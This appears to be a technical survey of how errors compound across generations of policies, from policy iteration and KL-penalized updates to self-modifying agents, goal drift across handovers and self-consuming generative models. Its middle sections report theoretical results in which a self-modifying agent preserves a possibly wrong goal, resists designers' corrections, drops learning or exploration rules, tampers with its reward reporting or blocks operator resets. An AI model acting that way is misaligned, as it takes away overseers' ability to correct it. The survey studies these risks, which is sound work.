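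Even a fixed step can keep the engine manager who repeats an error of 0.13 from cycling between the best policy and "never replace", for example if each generation moves only 1 percent of the way toward the policy that looks best. The first few generations start to keep worn engines occasionally. Once they do so about 2 percent of the time, the true values have changed enough that replacing looks better again, even to the mistaken manager. Later generations keep worn engines between about 2 and 3 percent of the time, and the loss stays below 0.03. The manager's judgement is as bad as before, but the manager now sees the effects of a mistake before it grows.

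Conservative policy iteration stops when no candidate seems to have a worthwhile advantage. If the search finds candidates within ε of the best average advantage, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² searches, with as high a probability as the designer chooses. For ε = 0.1 and R = 1, the limit is 7,200 generations. The final policy's loss then depends on how well the tested states cover those an optimal policy visits. The coefficient that measures this coverage is the mildest in Scherrer's ranking.

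The designer must be able to restart the system in a wide range of states to get good coverage. Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a corridor of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until then, its own experience contains no sign of which action is better, and no step size can compensate for that.

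Scherrer compares the options below, with constants omitted. The third method keeps every past policy and runs them from newest to oldest, much like a cycle that grows with each generation.

| Method | States that the tests must cover | Bound on the loss | Generations needed | Policies stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy iteration | those that any sequence of policies can reach | ε/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | 1 |
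| Conservative policy iteration | those that an optimal policy visits | ε/(1−γ)² | 1/ε² | all |
| All past policies in order | those that an optimal policy visits | ε·log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | all |

At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so running all past policies in order is much faster than taking conservative steps. It gives nearly the same protection, so in theory it is the best choice for a designer with enough storage. In practice, however, conservative steps have become standard.

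One reason may be that they are easy to approximate with a neural network, because the designer limits how far each round of training moves the network and stores nothing else. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, trace TRPO, PPO and GRPO, three algorithms used to train language models, back to conservative policy iteration. They also use the theory to analyse a new training method. When a model fails at a reasoning problem, it identifies the first wrong step in its own solution. The model then restarts from just before that step, samples several continuations and is trained only on those.

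In the analysis by Samanta and colleagues, p is the share of visited states where a clearly better action exists. Ordinary sampling mostly covers the other states. If a designer could recognize the improvable states perfectly and update the policy only there, the guarantee would need p² times as many samples, and the guaranteed gain per step would be 1/(2p) times as large. With p = 0.1, that means a hundredth of the samples and five times the gain. In effect, their method chooses the restart states that Kakade and Langford assumed the designer already had. Real models locate their errors imperfectly, but the method still beat GRPO across ten reasoning benchmarks and learned two to three times faster on a coding benchmark.

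The theorem's guarantee of improvement assumes accurate advantages, but neural networks supply only approximate ones. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (October 2025), Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues close part of this gap by changing the evaluation step. Their designer accepts a new value estimate only if it is nowhere below the previous one and applying the current policy's Bellman operator once would not lower it anywhere. An estimate that passes the second test can't exceed the policy's true value, because applying the operator repeatedly can only raise the estimate, and it converges to the true value.

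The designer thus has a lower bound on the performance of every generation, and this bound never decreases. A successor can still perform worse than its predecessor, but never worse than the bound. Eshwar and colleagues then choose the step size with a version of the performance difference lemma that uses the bound instead of the unknown true value. The drawbacks are that the tests must hold in every state, the first estimate must also pass them, and a weak set of possible estimates may leave the bound too low to be useful. In their simulations on small problems, the conservative version learned slowly on a task with rare rewards but often ended with a better policy.

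### Penalizing distance from the previous policy

A closely related change is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If qₖ(s,a) is the current estimate of the value of action a in state s, the successor maximizes

average of qₖ(s,a) under the new policy − η · KL(new policy, old policy)

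in each state, where η sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(qₖ/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the first policy chooses all actions equally often, then after k generations the probability of an action is proportional to

exp( (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ)/η )

The policy therefore depends on the sum of all past estimates instead of the latest one, so the penalty pools evidence from every generation as well as making updates more cautious. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) showed that the error bound for value iteration then depends on the average of the errors instead of an accumulation of individual errors. The bound also grows with the effective horizon instead of its square.

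To see the effect of averaging, take a single decision in which action A is truly better than action B by 0.05, and let η be 1. Suppose first that each generation misjudges this difference by +1 or −1, with equal chances. A greedy designer picks the wrong action half the time, however many generations pass. Under the penalty, the true differences add up to 5 after 100 generations, while the errors typically add up to about 10, so B still has about a 31 percent chance of being ahead. After 10,000 generations, the totals are 500 and about 100, and that chance falls to less than one in three million.

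Now suppose that every generation overrates B by 0.1. This error is a tenth as large, but it never changes sign. B looks better by 0.05 each time, and this adds up. After 100 generations, the policy prefers B by about 148 to 1. The penalty only delays the mistake, because each successor must stay close to a policy that has already moved toward B. Penalizing distance from the first policy would limit the drift, as would restarting each model from the same base.

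So the benefit depends on the kind of errors the designer makes. In the infinite chain, each state receives an error of +1 in one round and −1 in the next. These errors do as much damage as possible to a greedy designer, but their average after 50 rounds is at most 0.02 in any state. Other patterns are worse for the penalized method, and constant errors are the worst. The bound also depends on the largest average error in any state. With 10,000 states and independent errors of ±1, the typical average after 100 generations is 0.1, but the largest is about 0.4.

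Averaging also prolongs the influence of old estimates. Many algorithms add a second term that rewards randomness, so that this influence shrinks by a factor β every round. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) shows how β governs the trade-off between averaging out errors and recovering quickly from a bad starting point. A stronger penalty brings β closer to 1 and averages over more rounds. With β = 0.99, independent errors of ±1 leave a typical error of 0.07, and with β = 0.999 they leave 0.02. But if γ is 0.9, the effect of a bad starting point halves about every 7 rounds without the penalty, every 69 rounds with β = 0.99, and every 693 rounds with β = 0.999.

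Storage is another difficulty, because a designer who uses a table of values can keep a running sum, but a sum of neural networks is not a network of the same size. Most programs therefore approximate the penalized update with a few steps of training, which introduces an improvement error. Davey and colleagues instead keep the last M estimates and compute the policy directly from them. They prove that, for a large enough M, dropping the older estimates causes no improvement error, and that its effect on error averaging shrinks exponentially as M grows. Their proof also covers policy iteration, which earlier work on this averaging effect had left open. On a set of simplified video games, performance rose with M up to a point and then came close to that of a program that kept every estimate.

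How well real errors cancel is less certain. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks. If a designer trains each new network from the previous one, or on much of the same data, the estimates will tend to share errors, which then act like the constant 0.1 in the example. Adding more generations doesn't reduce these shared errors, but using a different source of evidence might.

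### Letting the errors shrink

The remaining option is to make each generation more accurate than the last. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, worked out how fast the loss then falls. They start from a bound by Scherrer and colleagues in which the errors enter as a discounted sum:

loss after N rounds ≤ (2/(1−γ)) · [ γe_{N−1} + γ²e_{N−2} + … + γᴺ·(initial error) ]

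Here eₜ is the evaluation error plus the improvement error in round t, both measured in the worst state. If eₜ goes to zero, so does the loss, at whatever speed the errors shrink. Even errors that fall as slowly as 1/log t are enough. The speed matters only for the rate:

- If each error is more than γ times the previous one in the long run, the loss falls in proportion to the errors.
- If the errors shrink faster than that, the loss falls in proportion to γᴺ, as it would without any errors.

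Making the errors shrink much faster than γᵗ therefore helps little. With γ = 0.99 and errors of 1/t, the bound is about 22 after 1,000 rounds and 0.2 after 100,000. If the error stayed at 1, the bound would level off at 19,800.

Greater accuracy requires much more data, though. Errors from random sampling are typically inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reaching an error of 1/t in round t takes about t² samples. The thousandth generation would need a million times as many samples as the first. If none of the available estimates fits the true values, more data cannot reduce the error below the distance to the closest one.

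Smirnova and Dohmatob were mainly interested in errors that designers introduce on purpose. Rewarding a policy for randomness helps it explore but also distorts the goal, and they treat this distortion as one more error in their theorem. If the designer gradually reduces the reward for randomness to zero, the policy still converges to the best one for the original goal. Reducing it too quickly leaves too little exploration, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose the schedule for a given problem.

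The result also depends on old errors fading by a factor of γ per round. Errors of 1/t have an infinite sum, and they are harmless here only because the early ones lose their influence. If inherited errors persist in full (a = 1), the same errors could add up to about 14 after a million generations and keep growing without limit. Errors must then shrink faster to keep the total finite. With errors of 1/t², for instance, the total never exceeds 1.65.

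## Theory: agents that can replace their own policy

The bounds so far assume a fixed procedure for picking each successor, but a system that can edit its own code can replace that procedure too. This ability doesn't reduce a perfect optimizer's performance, but it can eventually destroy the performance of an optimizer that starts out slightly imperfect.

### Actions that name the next policy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models each action as having two parts. At step t, the agent chooses what to do in the world and which policy it will use at step t+1. An agent that always chooses its current policy never modifies itself.

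A policy in this model can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so an ordinary learning program counts as a single policy even though its behaviour changes with experience. Self-modification means replacing that program, either deliberately or by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

Whether an agent's option to replace its own policy is dangerous depends on how the agent values its choices. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent replace its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns 1.

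A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. It exploits the bug because it will then give the top score to any outcome on the board. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whichever policy it names. It sees no difference between using the bug and leaving it alone, so it may ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that the policy it names will take over. It leaves the bug alone because using it would produce a successor that doesn't try to win.

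Everitt and colleagues prove that the option to self-modify is harmless for realistic agents. If the first policy, π₁, perfectly optimizes the first utility function, u₁, then in every history the agent reaches, the current policy acts exactly as well as π₁ would, judged by u₁.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy chooses perfectly according to u₁, and consider a successor that would act worse than π₁ after some observation. By assumption, the agent gives every observation a positive probability, so naming this successor has strictly lower expected utility than naming π₁, and the current policy will not do it. The successor it does name therefore also chooses perfectly, and the same argument applies at the next step.

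This theorem formalizes Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem holds whether or not u₁ is what the designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant the agent to learn its utility function over time, the agent may modify itself to stop learning it. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess player might still tamper with the program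 that reports who won.

### Four ways to fall short of perfection

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but drops the assumption of perfect rationality. It defines the loss at step t as the gap between the best attainable future value and the value the agent will attain, both discounted from step t, so a loss in the distant future counts as much as it would to someone living then. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed 1/(1−γ).

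They consider four kinds of agent:

- An ε-optimizer makes choices worth at most ε less than the best available choice, counting all discounted future effects.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by at most ε in any history.
- An ε-ignorant agent misjudges the probability of any set of next observations by at most ε.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*.

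Each of the last three agents chooses perfectly given its own flawed knowledge. The table gives the bounds, with examples for ε = 0.01. In the last row, h is the number of steps after which discounting halves a reward's weight.

| Imperfection | Largest loss at step t | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at first, later 10 | 0.01 at first, later 100 |
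| Wrong utility | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 | 99.5 |
| Wrong discounting | about (2(γ*)^h − 1)/(1−γ*) | 87 if γ* = 0.99 | 867 if γ* = 0.999 |

With a wrong utility function, the agent misjudges the value of any policy by at most ε/(1−γ). It can overrate a bad policy and underrate a good one by that much, so choosing the bad one can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ). Singh and Yee's bound for misjudged rewards is the same. Random errors are not much safer, since Tětek and colleagues describe a case in which each utility is randomly too high or too low and the expected loss is still a quarter of the bound.

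Wrong beliefs do more damage because the errors compound within a single plan. If each prediction can be off by 0.01, a prediction of the next n observations can be off by 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half at n = 69. Steps that far ahead hardly count at γ = 0.9, but they do at γ = 0.99, where the bound on the loss is 99.5 out of an attainable value of 100. A simple example comes fairly close to this bound. One action is safe, the other has a 2 percent chance per step of ending all future reward, and the agent believes that both have a 1 percent chance. If it always takes the dangerous action, it loses about two thirds of the attainable value.

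Impatience can also cause large losses. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives the first 6.6 steps as much weight as all later steps combined, so it may sacrifice all later reward for them. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, that trade loses 87 out of a possible 100 in value.

None of these three bounds grows with t, however large it is. Each of these agents is a perfect optimizer by its own standards, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to it. It never chooses a successor that looks worse to it, and its successors inherit the same flawed knowledge. The same mechanism therefore preserves a goal whether it is correct or slightly wrong. This would not hold if each generation had to re-create the goal and made new mistakes each time.

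If an agent has all four imperfections, its loss is at most the sum of the four bounds. Only the bound for imperfect choice grows over time.

### How the loss from imperfect choice grows

That bound has a short proof. Suppose that from step t onward, the agent's policies will lose δ on average, counted from step t. Counted from step 1, the same loss is worth only γ^(t−1)·δ. The first policy is an ε-optimizer, and its choice includes the choice of a successor, so everything that follows can cost at most ε:

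γ^(t−1)·δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

The loss also can't exceed 1/(1−γ), which is all there is to lose. The two limits are equal at

t = 1 + ln(ε(1−γ))/ln γ

With ε = 0.01, this is about 67 at γ = 0.9 and about 917 at γ = 0.99. From then on, the initial guarantee doesn't rule out even the worst possible behaviour.

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that behaves this badly. It has a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0, and each policy specifies the next in a fixed sequence. At γ = 0.9, the first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Measured from the first step, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0095, so the first policy is within 0.01 of the best. Measured from step 67, the loss is 10, the maximum possible, because the agent earns nothing from then on.

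This agent's rewards would look perfect for 66 steps. By step 60, though, the loss is 4.8 out of 10, because the failure is only seven steps away. To detect the failure in time, someone would have to examine the successors that the current policy will name.

Greater initial accuracy doesn't help for long. Making ε ten times smaller delays total loss by 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and by 229 steps at γ = 0.99. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at step 1,000 with γ = 0.9, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁶.

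The bound also holds only on average over what the agent may observe. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, the first observation is a rare one with probability 0.001. The agent names a successor that behaves perfectly after the common observation and earns nothing after the rare one. At γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the rare observation loses 9, almost everything, at the second step. This adds only 0.009 to the expected loss, so the agent is still within 0.01 of the best on average.

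Self-modification can do little to offset this risk. As long as the first policy remains an ε-optimizer in the situation the agent has reached, a later policy can improve on it by at most ε but can be worse by as much as 1/(1−γ).

### Why the horizon has opposite effects

In dynamic programming, a longer horizon makes errors more costly, and the long-run loss can reach 2γε/(1−γ)². For a self-modifying ε-optimizer, a longer horizon slows the decline. With ε = 0.01, the two results compare as follows:

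| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run bound for policy iteration | 1.8 | 198 |
| Growth of the self-modification bound per step | 11 percent | 1 percent |
| Steps for that bound to double | 6.6 | 69 |
| Step at which it allows total loss | about 67 | about 917 |

The results are consistent because ε means something different in each. In policy iteration, ε limits the error of each generation's evaluation, and these errors add up more over a longer horizon. For an ε-optimizer, ε limits the total loss from all future mistakes, discounted to the first step. Only the weight that the first policy gives to future rewards limits the mistakes of later policies, and that weight shrinks by a factor of γ with every step.

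For example, suppose that γ is 0.9 and the engine manager starts with the best policy but misjudges its value by up to 0.01 in every generation. That error is too small to change the decision, so every successor keeps replacing worn engines. Now suppose instead that the only guarantee is that the manager's entire plan, including the choice of successors, is within 0.01 of the best plan when valued from the first period. After 52 periods, the manager can then hand the job to a successor that never replaces an engine. That successor loses up to 2.31 from then on, but the loss is less than 0.01 when discounted to the first period.

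The self-modification bound fits the inequality e(k+1) ≤ a·e(k) + b with a = 1/γ and b = 0. This puts it in the regime where a is above 1, even though later policies need not magnify their predecessors' mistakes. The factor 1/γ is the rate at which the original guarantee weakens as the agent moves past the moment when it applied. Heavier discounting, which means a smaller γ, makes the guarantee weaken faster.

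The guarantee therefore covers only about seven effective horizons at γ = 0.9 and nine at γ = 0.99. Over a fixed period without discounting, the guarantee would not weaken, because a loss at the end would count as much as one at the start. Tětek and colleagues suggest this case for future work.

Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. People who discount it the same way lose at most ε by their own values. But designers often use discounting only because planning far ahead is hard, and Tětek and colleagues consider the decline serious in that case.

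### What the growing bound assumes

The theorem describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues stress that it shows only that a small initial error does not rule out this much deterioration, not that every ε-optimizer will deteriorate this much. Their agent needs a sequence of successors that go wrong just when later outcomes stop mattering to the first policy. If an agent's mistakes were unrelated to timing, they would be unlikely to all occur late. A system that trains its successors mainly on near-term results is more worrying, because that training does little to shape their long-term behaviour.

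The model also lets the agent install any named policy at any step. Real systems have narrower options, though Tětek and colleagues argue that many small changes could add up to almost any change over enough time. They also assume that the utility function gives no reward or penalty for self-modification. Penalising self-modification could keep the first policy in place, but might also block useful changes, such as switching to a faster program with the same behaviour.

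The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves in effect assumes that an unmodified agent stays within ε of the best in every situation. Without that assumption, a fixed policy could also work well for 66 steps and then stop, since policies may depend on history, and it would still be within 0.01 of the best at the start. Self-modification is dangerous because it can remove the decision procedure that guaranteed near-best performance in every situation.

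Outside correction could restore the guarantee. Suppose the first policy is within 0.01 of the best in every situation, as it is in the example with 66 good policies. If an operator reinstalled that policy every ten steps, the guarantee would start again each time. At γ = 0.9, the loss would stay below 0.04 on average instead of rising to 10. The theorem does not cover such corrections, and the work of Everitt and colleagues suggests that an agent whose goals have changed may try to prevent the reset.

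Tětek and colleagues treat the loss as a proxy for misalignment, but in their example the loss grows because the policies get worse, while the utility function stays the same. The later policies might be incompetent, or they might be competent at pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that rewards the agent for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to tell which has happened.

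It is also unclear whether agents would modify themselves less if they knew they were imperfect. Tětek and colleagues raise this question but note that an agent's reasoning about its own errors can contain errors too.

### Requiring a proof from every successor

An agent could try to avoid these errors by accepting a change only after proving that it is safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its code, but only after it proves that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

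A useful successor may be smarter than its designer, who then can't predict what it will do. The article *Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched for them and had good reason to believe that the search was aimed at winning. Likewise, a designer must argue that a successor's actions will be acceptable without listing them. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares devoted a technical report to this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New report* (2015), presents the problem as part of keeping the result of an "intelligence explosion" aligned with human interests.

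Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had shown in 2013 why the obvious argument fails. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, and it reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

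The agent needs a proof of the second step within T, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, blocks this. The theorem says that for any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. If T could prove that implication for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent T cannot prove, in general, that the statements it proves are true.

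The agent could still check each of the successor's possible actions separately, but it would then have to do the successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

An agent can use a stronger formal system to justify trusting a successor that uses a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can no longer approve a successor that relies on proofs in T₀. Even if no successor makes a mistake, each is less able to justify trusting the next, so the number of safe replacements is fixed from the start.

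Some researchers doubt that the obstacle matters in practice, since programmers routinely verify important properties of software despite theorems showing that no method works for every program. One compromise is to keep the proof checker outside the part of the program that can change. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, and argues that advances in verification and language models make the idea worth revisiting. Such proofs can preserve a stated property over any number of changes, as long as the checker stays the same and the property captures what people care about. Pu and colleagues warn that changing the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification.

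Other systems replace the proof with a test. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues approximate Schmidhuber's design with coding agents that edit their own code. They found that an agent's score on a coding benchmark is an unreliable guide to how much its descendants improve.

### Trust without proof

Researchers call an agent's properties "tiling" if the agent has no motive to change them, so that they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for agents that tile by weighing probabilities instead of requiring proofs. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but had not shown that such agents tile.

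Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses a response to every possible observation at once. If results depend only on its outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. But it has already made all its decisions, so it has no later ones to trust.

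A more realistic version chooses each response separately, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. This gives the agent a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases.

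Demski and colleagues prove that this version also has no strict preference for self-modification, under several strong assumptions. The agent must know the rule by which it will choose later, but not the choice itself. Each modification may change the response to only one observation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it nearly violates the requirement that successors be unpredictable.

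They expect that future theorems can relax the limit on modifications, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience. A permanent change affects infinitely many later decisions, so no agent can observe all its consequences in finite time. The self-modifying ε-optimizer has a similar problem, since it can fail later than any period someone has checked.

An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent that underestimates the value of its later choice by up to ε. The proof uses this bound only once, so the error does not grow, and the agent prefers a modification by at most ε. The note also gives conditions under which this preference averages out to zero as the agent learns.

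This is encouraging for a single decision, but it doesn't settle what happens over many generations. An agent that is at most ε wrong about one modification resembles an ε-optimizer at its first step, and the loss may still grow later. An average of zero also allows occasional large errors. If the error is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the average is only 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, but the agent has made 100 serious mistakes, and one irreversible modification could do lasting harm. The proof also uses a single set of estimates for the agent and its modified version, and the note leaves open what happens if the successor forms its own.

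Current work addresses that case more directly. It uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Abram Demski's mentor profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme, describes a model with two reasoners that use this method. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other progress in AI. The aim is to find out when the first should trust the second. *What comes with cheap math*, a post about the same project, presents it as a partial model of when recursive self-improvement goes well or badly.

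## Theory: what happens when the goal is inherited too

The self-modifying agents in these theorems pass on an exact copy of their utility function. A language model that trains its successor usually cannot do that, because it passes on its goal through examples, grades or instructions, and the successor's version comes out slightly different. The next successor starts from that version, so the goal can drift even if every generation pursues its own goal perfectly.

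### A slightly different reward at each handover

Let r₀ be the original reward, and suppose that each handover changes the reward for any action in any state by at most δ. After k handovers, the reward differs from r₀ by at most kδ, because the changes can at worst all point the same way. A successor that perfectly optimizes this reward is an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to kδ. The bound for a wrong utility function therefore limits its loss, judged by r₀, to

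2kδ/(1−γ)

This follows easily from that bound and is not a separate published theorem. With δ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and k = 50, the loss can reach 10 out of a possible 100.

The loss is much smaller when measured by the predecessor's own goal. By that standard, each successor loses at most 2δ/(1−γ), which is 0.2, and this bound is the same at every handover. A designer who tolerates a loss of 0.2 would therefore approve all fifty handovers.

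This is the case a = 1 and b = δ of the inequality e(k+1) ≤ a·e(k) + b. Unlike value errors under a fixed reward, these errors do not fade, because nothing moves the reward back toward r₀.

How fast it drifts depends on whether the errors share a direction. If each handover adds +δ or −δ at random, with equal chances, the variances add up, and the typical change at a given state is √k·δ. A constant bias gives the full kδ:

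| Handovers | Change under a constant bias | Bound on the loss under that bias | Typical change at one state under random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.022 |

Under a constant bias, the bound allows total loss after 500 handovers. Random errors would typically take 2,500 handovers to change the reward at one state by even 0.05. But the bound depends on the state that has drifted most, and generations that share a training method and graders are likely to share a bias.

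The goal can drift without changing behaviour. Suppose each handover in the engine problem raises the apparent cost of replacing an engine by 0.01, starting from the true cost of 0.5. Replacing worn engines remains the best policy until the apparent cost passes about 1.109, so every manager acts perfectly by the original reward for the first 60 handovers. After the 61st, the manager stops replacing engines and loses 2.31. If the errors were random but the same size, a typical chain would need about 3,700 handovers to drift that far.

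Access to the original reward r₀ can keep the accumulated error bounded. If each generation uses r₀ to remove a tenth of the accumulated difference before adding its own error, a falls to 0.9, the reward stays within 10δ of the original, and the loss bound in the first example never exceeds 2. Few real chains have a written reward to consult, but training data or human judges can serve as a similar reference.

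### Judges who keep their preferences

Some image generators offer four versions of each picture, and users' favourites end up in later training sets. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. The system draws N candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is a fixed reward. The next model trains on the picks.

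When N is large, each round multiplies the probability of x by exp(r(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. After k rounds, the total factor is exp(k·r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that a single run of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model on people's preferences, gives the same result if its penalty for moving away from the first model has weight 1/k. The first model's influence weakens with every round, and small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. If two outputs start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one is about 20 times as common after 30 rounds and about 22,000 times as common after 100.

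The users' reward is the fixed standard here, and the model ends up optimizing for it. But a small, persistent error in the reward grows as quickly as a real difference in quality, and variety disappears in both cases.

Reference data, either real or from the first model, can limit both effects. Let c be the share of curated output in each training set. Picking one of N candidates can multiply an output's probability by at most N. So if Mₖ is the largest factor by which any output has become more common than in the reference data,

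Mₖ₊₁ ≤ cN·Mₖ + (1−c)

This has the same form as before, with a = cN. If c is below 1/N, M never exceeds (1−c)/(1−cN). For example, with four candidates (N = 4) and a curated share of one sixth (c = 1/6), no output becomes more than 2.5 times as common as in the reference data. Ferbach and colleagues prove an equivalent limit on the KL divergence from the reference data. Without the reference data, c is 1 and a is N, so the argument gives no upper bound.

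Real data can provide too little protection if some users try to mislead the model. In experiments with malicious selection, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not prevent misalignment.

Different judges may also want different things. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, study a loop with two judges whose preferences are fixed. An Owner, such as the developer, selects outputs for training, and the Public then selects from what the new model produces. If their sets of favourite outputs overlap, everything outside the overlap disappears exponentially fast. If the sets do not overlap, the Owner has most of the power under their theorem, because the only outputs that survive are those the Public likes best among the Owner's favourites.

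That last result depends on the Owner's selection determining the next model directly, while the Public's selection only enters the pool of data. If both selections fully shaped the next model and each chose from very many candidates, their effects would multiply, and the outputs with the highest sum of the two rewards would survive regardless of who chose first.

Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for such loops. Whenever the two sets of favourites differ, no loop can simultaneously keep the outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting distribution. So a chain can lose part of what people wanted even though nobody's preferences have changed.

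Alternating between judges at random works better. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model in which each selection uses one reward with probability q and another with probability 1−q. If each reward strongly favours its own group of outputs, selections under the first reward nearly always come from the first group, so that group makes up about q of the next training set, whatever its share was before. If each reward boosts the other group at most 5 percent as much as its own, and q is 0.7, the first group's long-run share stays between 68 and 74 percent, even without real data.

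The probability q serves as a fixed reference. If each group's influence instead matched its share of the model's latest output, nothing would restore the original balance. With 1,000 selections per round, chance alone would typically move an even split by about 15 percentage points in 100 rounds, and eventually one group would vanish.

### Users whose preferences follow the model

People who spend time with a model's output may come to like it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add this effect to the curation loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They describe each output by a list of features, such as topic or tone, and users' preferences by a direction in the space of features. An output's reward is how well its features match that direction, and a number τ sets how strongly reward affects choice. After each round, the preferences move part of the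 way toward the average features of the model's new output.

A small case of this model shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are two unrelated outputs, A and B, many candidates per choice, and users whose preferences fully match the latest mix. Let L be the log-odds of A, meaning the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. Then

Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ + τ·tanh(Lₖ/2)

Near an even split, tanh(L/2) is about L/2, so each round multiplies the imbalance by 1 + τ/2, which is 1.1 at τ = 0.2. A model that starts with 51 percent A produces 53 percent after 10 rounds, 67 percent after 30 and more than 95 percent after 49. If it had started with 49 percent A, B's share would have grown in the same way. These users learn to like A because they see more of it, whereas users with a fixed preference for B would have reversed A's early lead.

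Wei and colleagues show that, without reference data, the general model has an end state for every possible output in which the model produces only that output and users want nothing else. Their lock-in theorem covers only some starting points, though. For unrelated outputs, it requires one output to already make up at least 87.5 percent of what the model produces. In their image experiments, an even mix of ten classes still became more than 95 percent aeroplanes when users initially preferred aeroplanes, and mostly cats when they initially preferred cats. But users' preferences moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's output each round, so fixed preferences would probably have led to much the same result.

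Reference data can remove the dependence on the starting point. With two outputs, if the reference data contain equal amounts of A and B and curated output again makes up a share c of each training set, the factor near an even split becomes c(1 + τ/2). At τ = 0.2, this factor is below 1 when c is below 91 percent, and every starting mix then converges to an even split.

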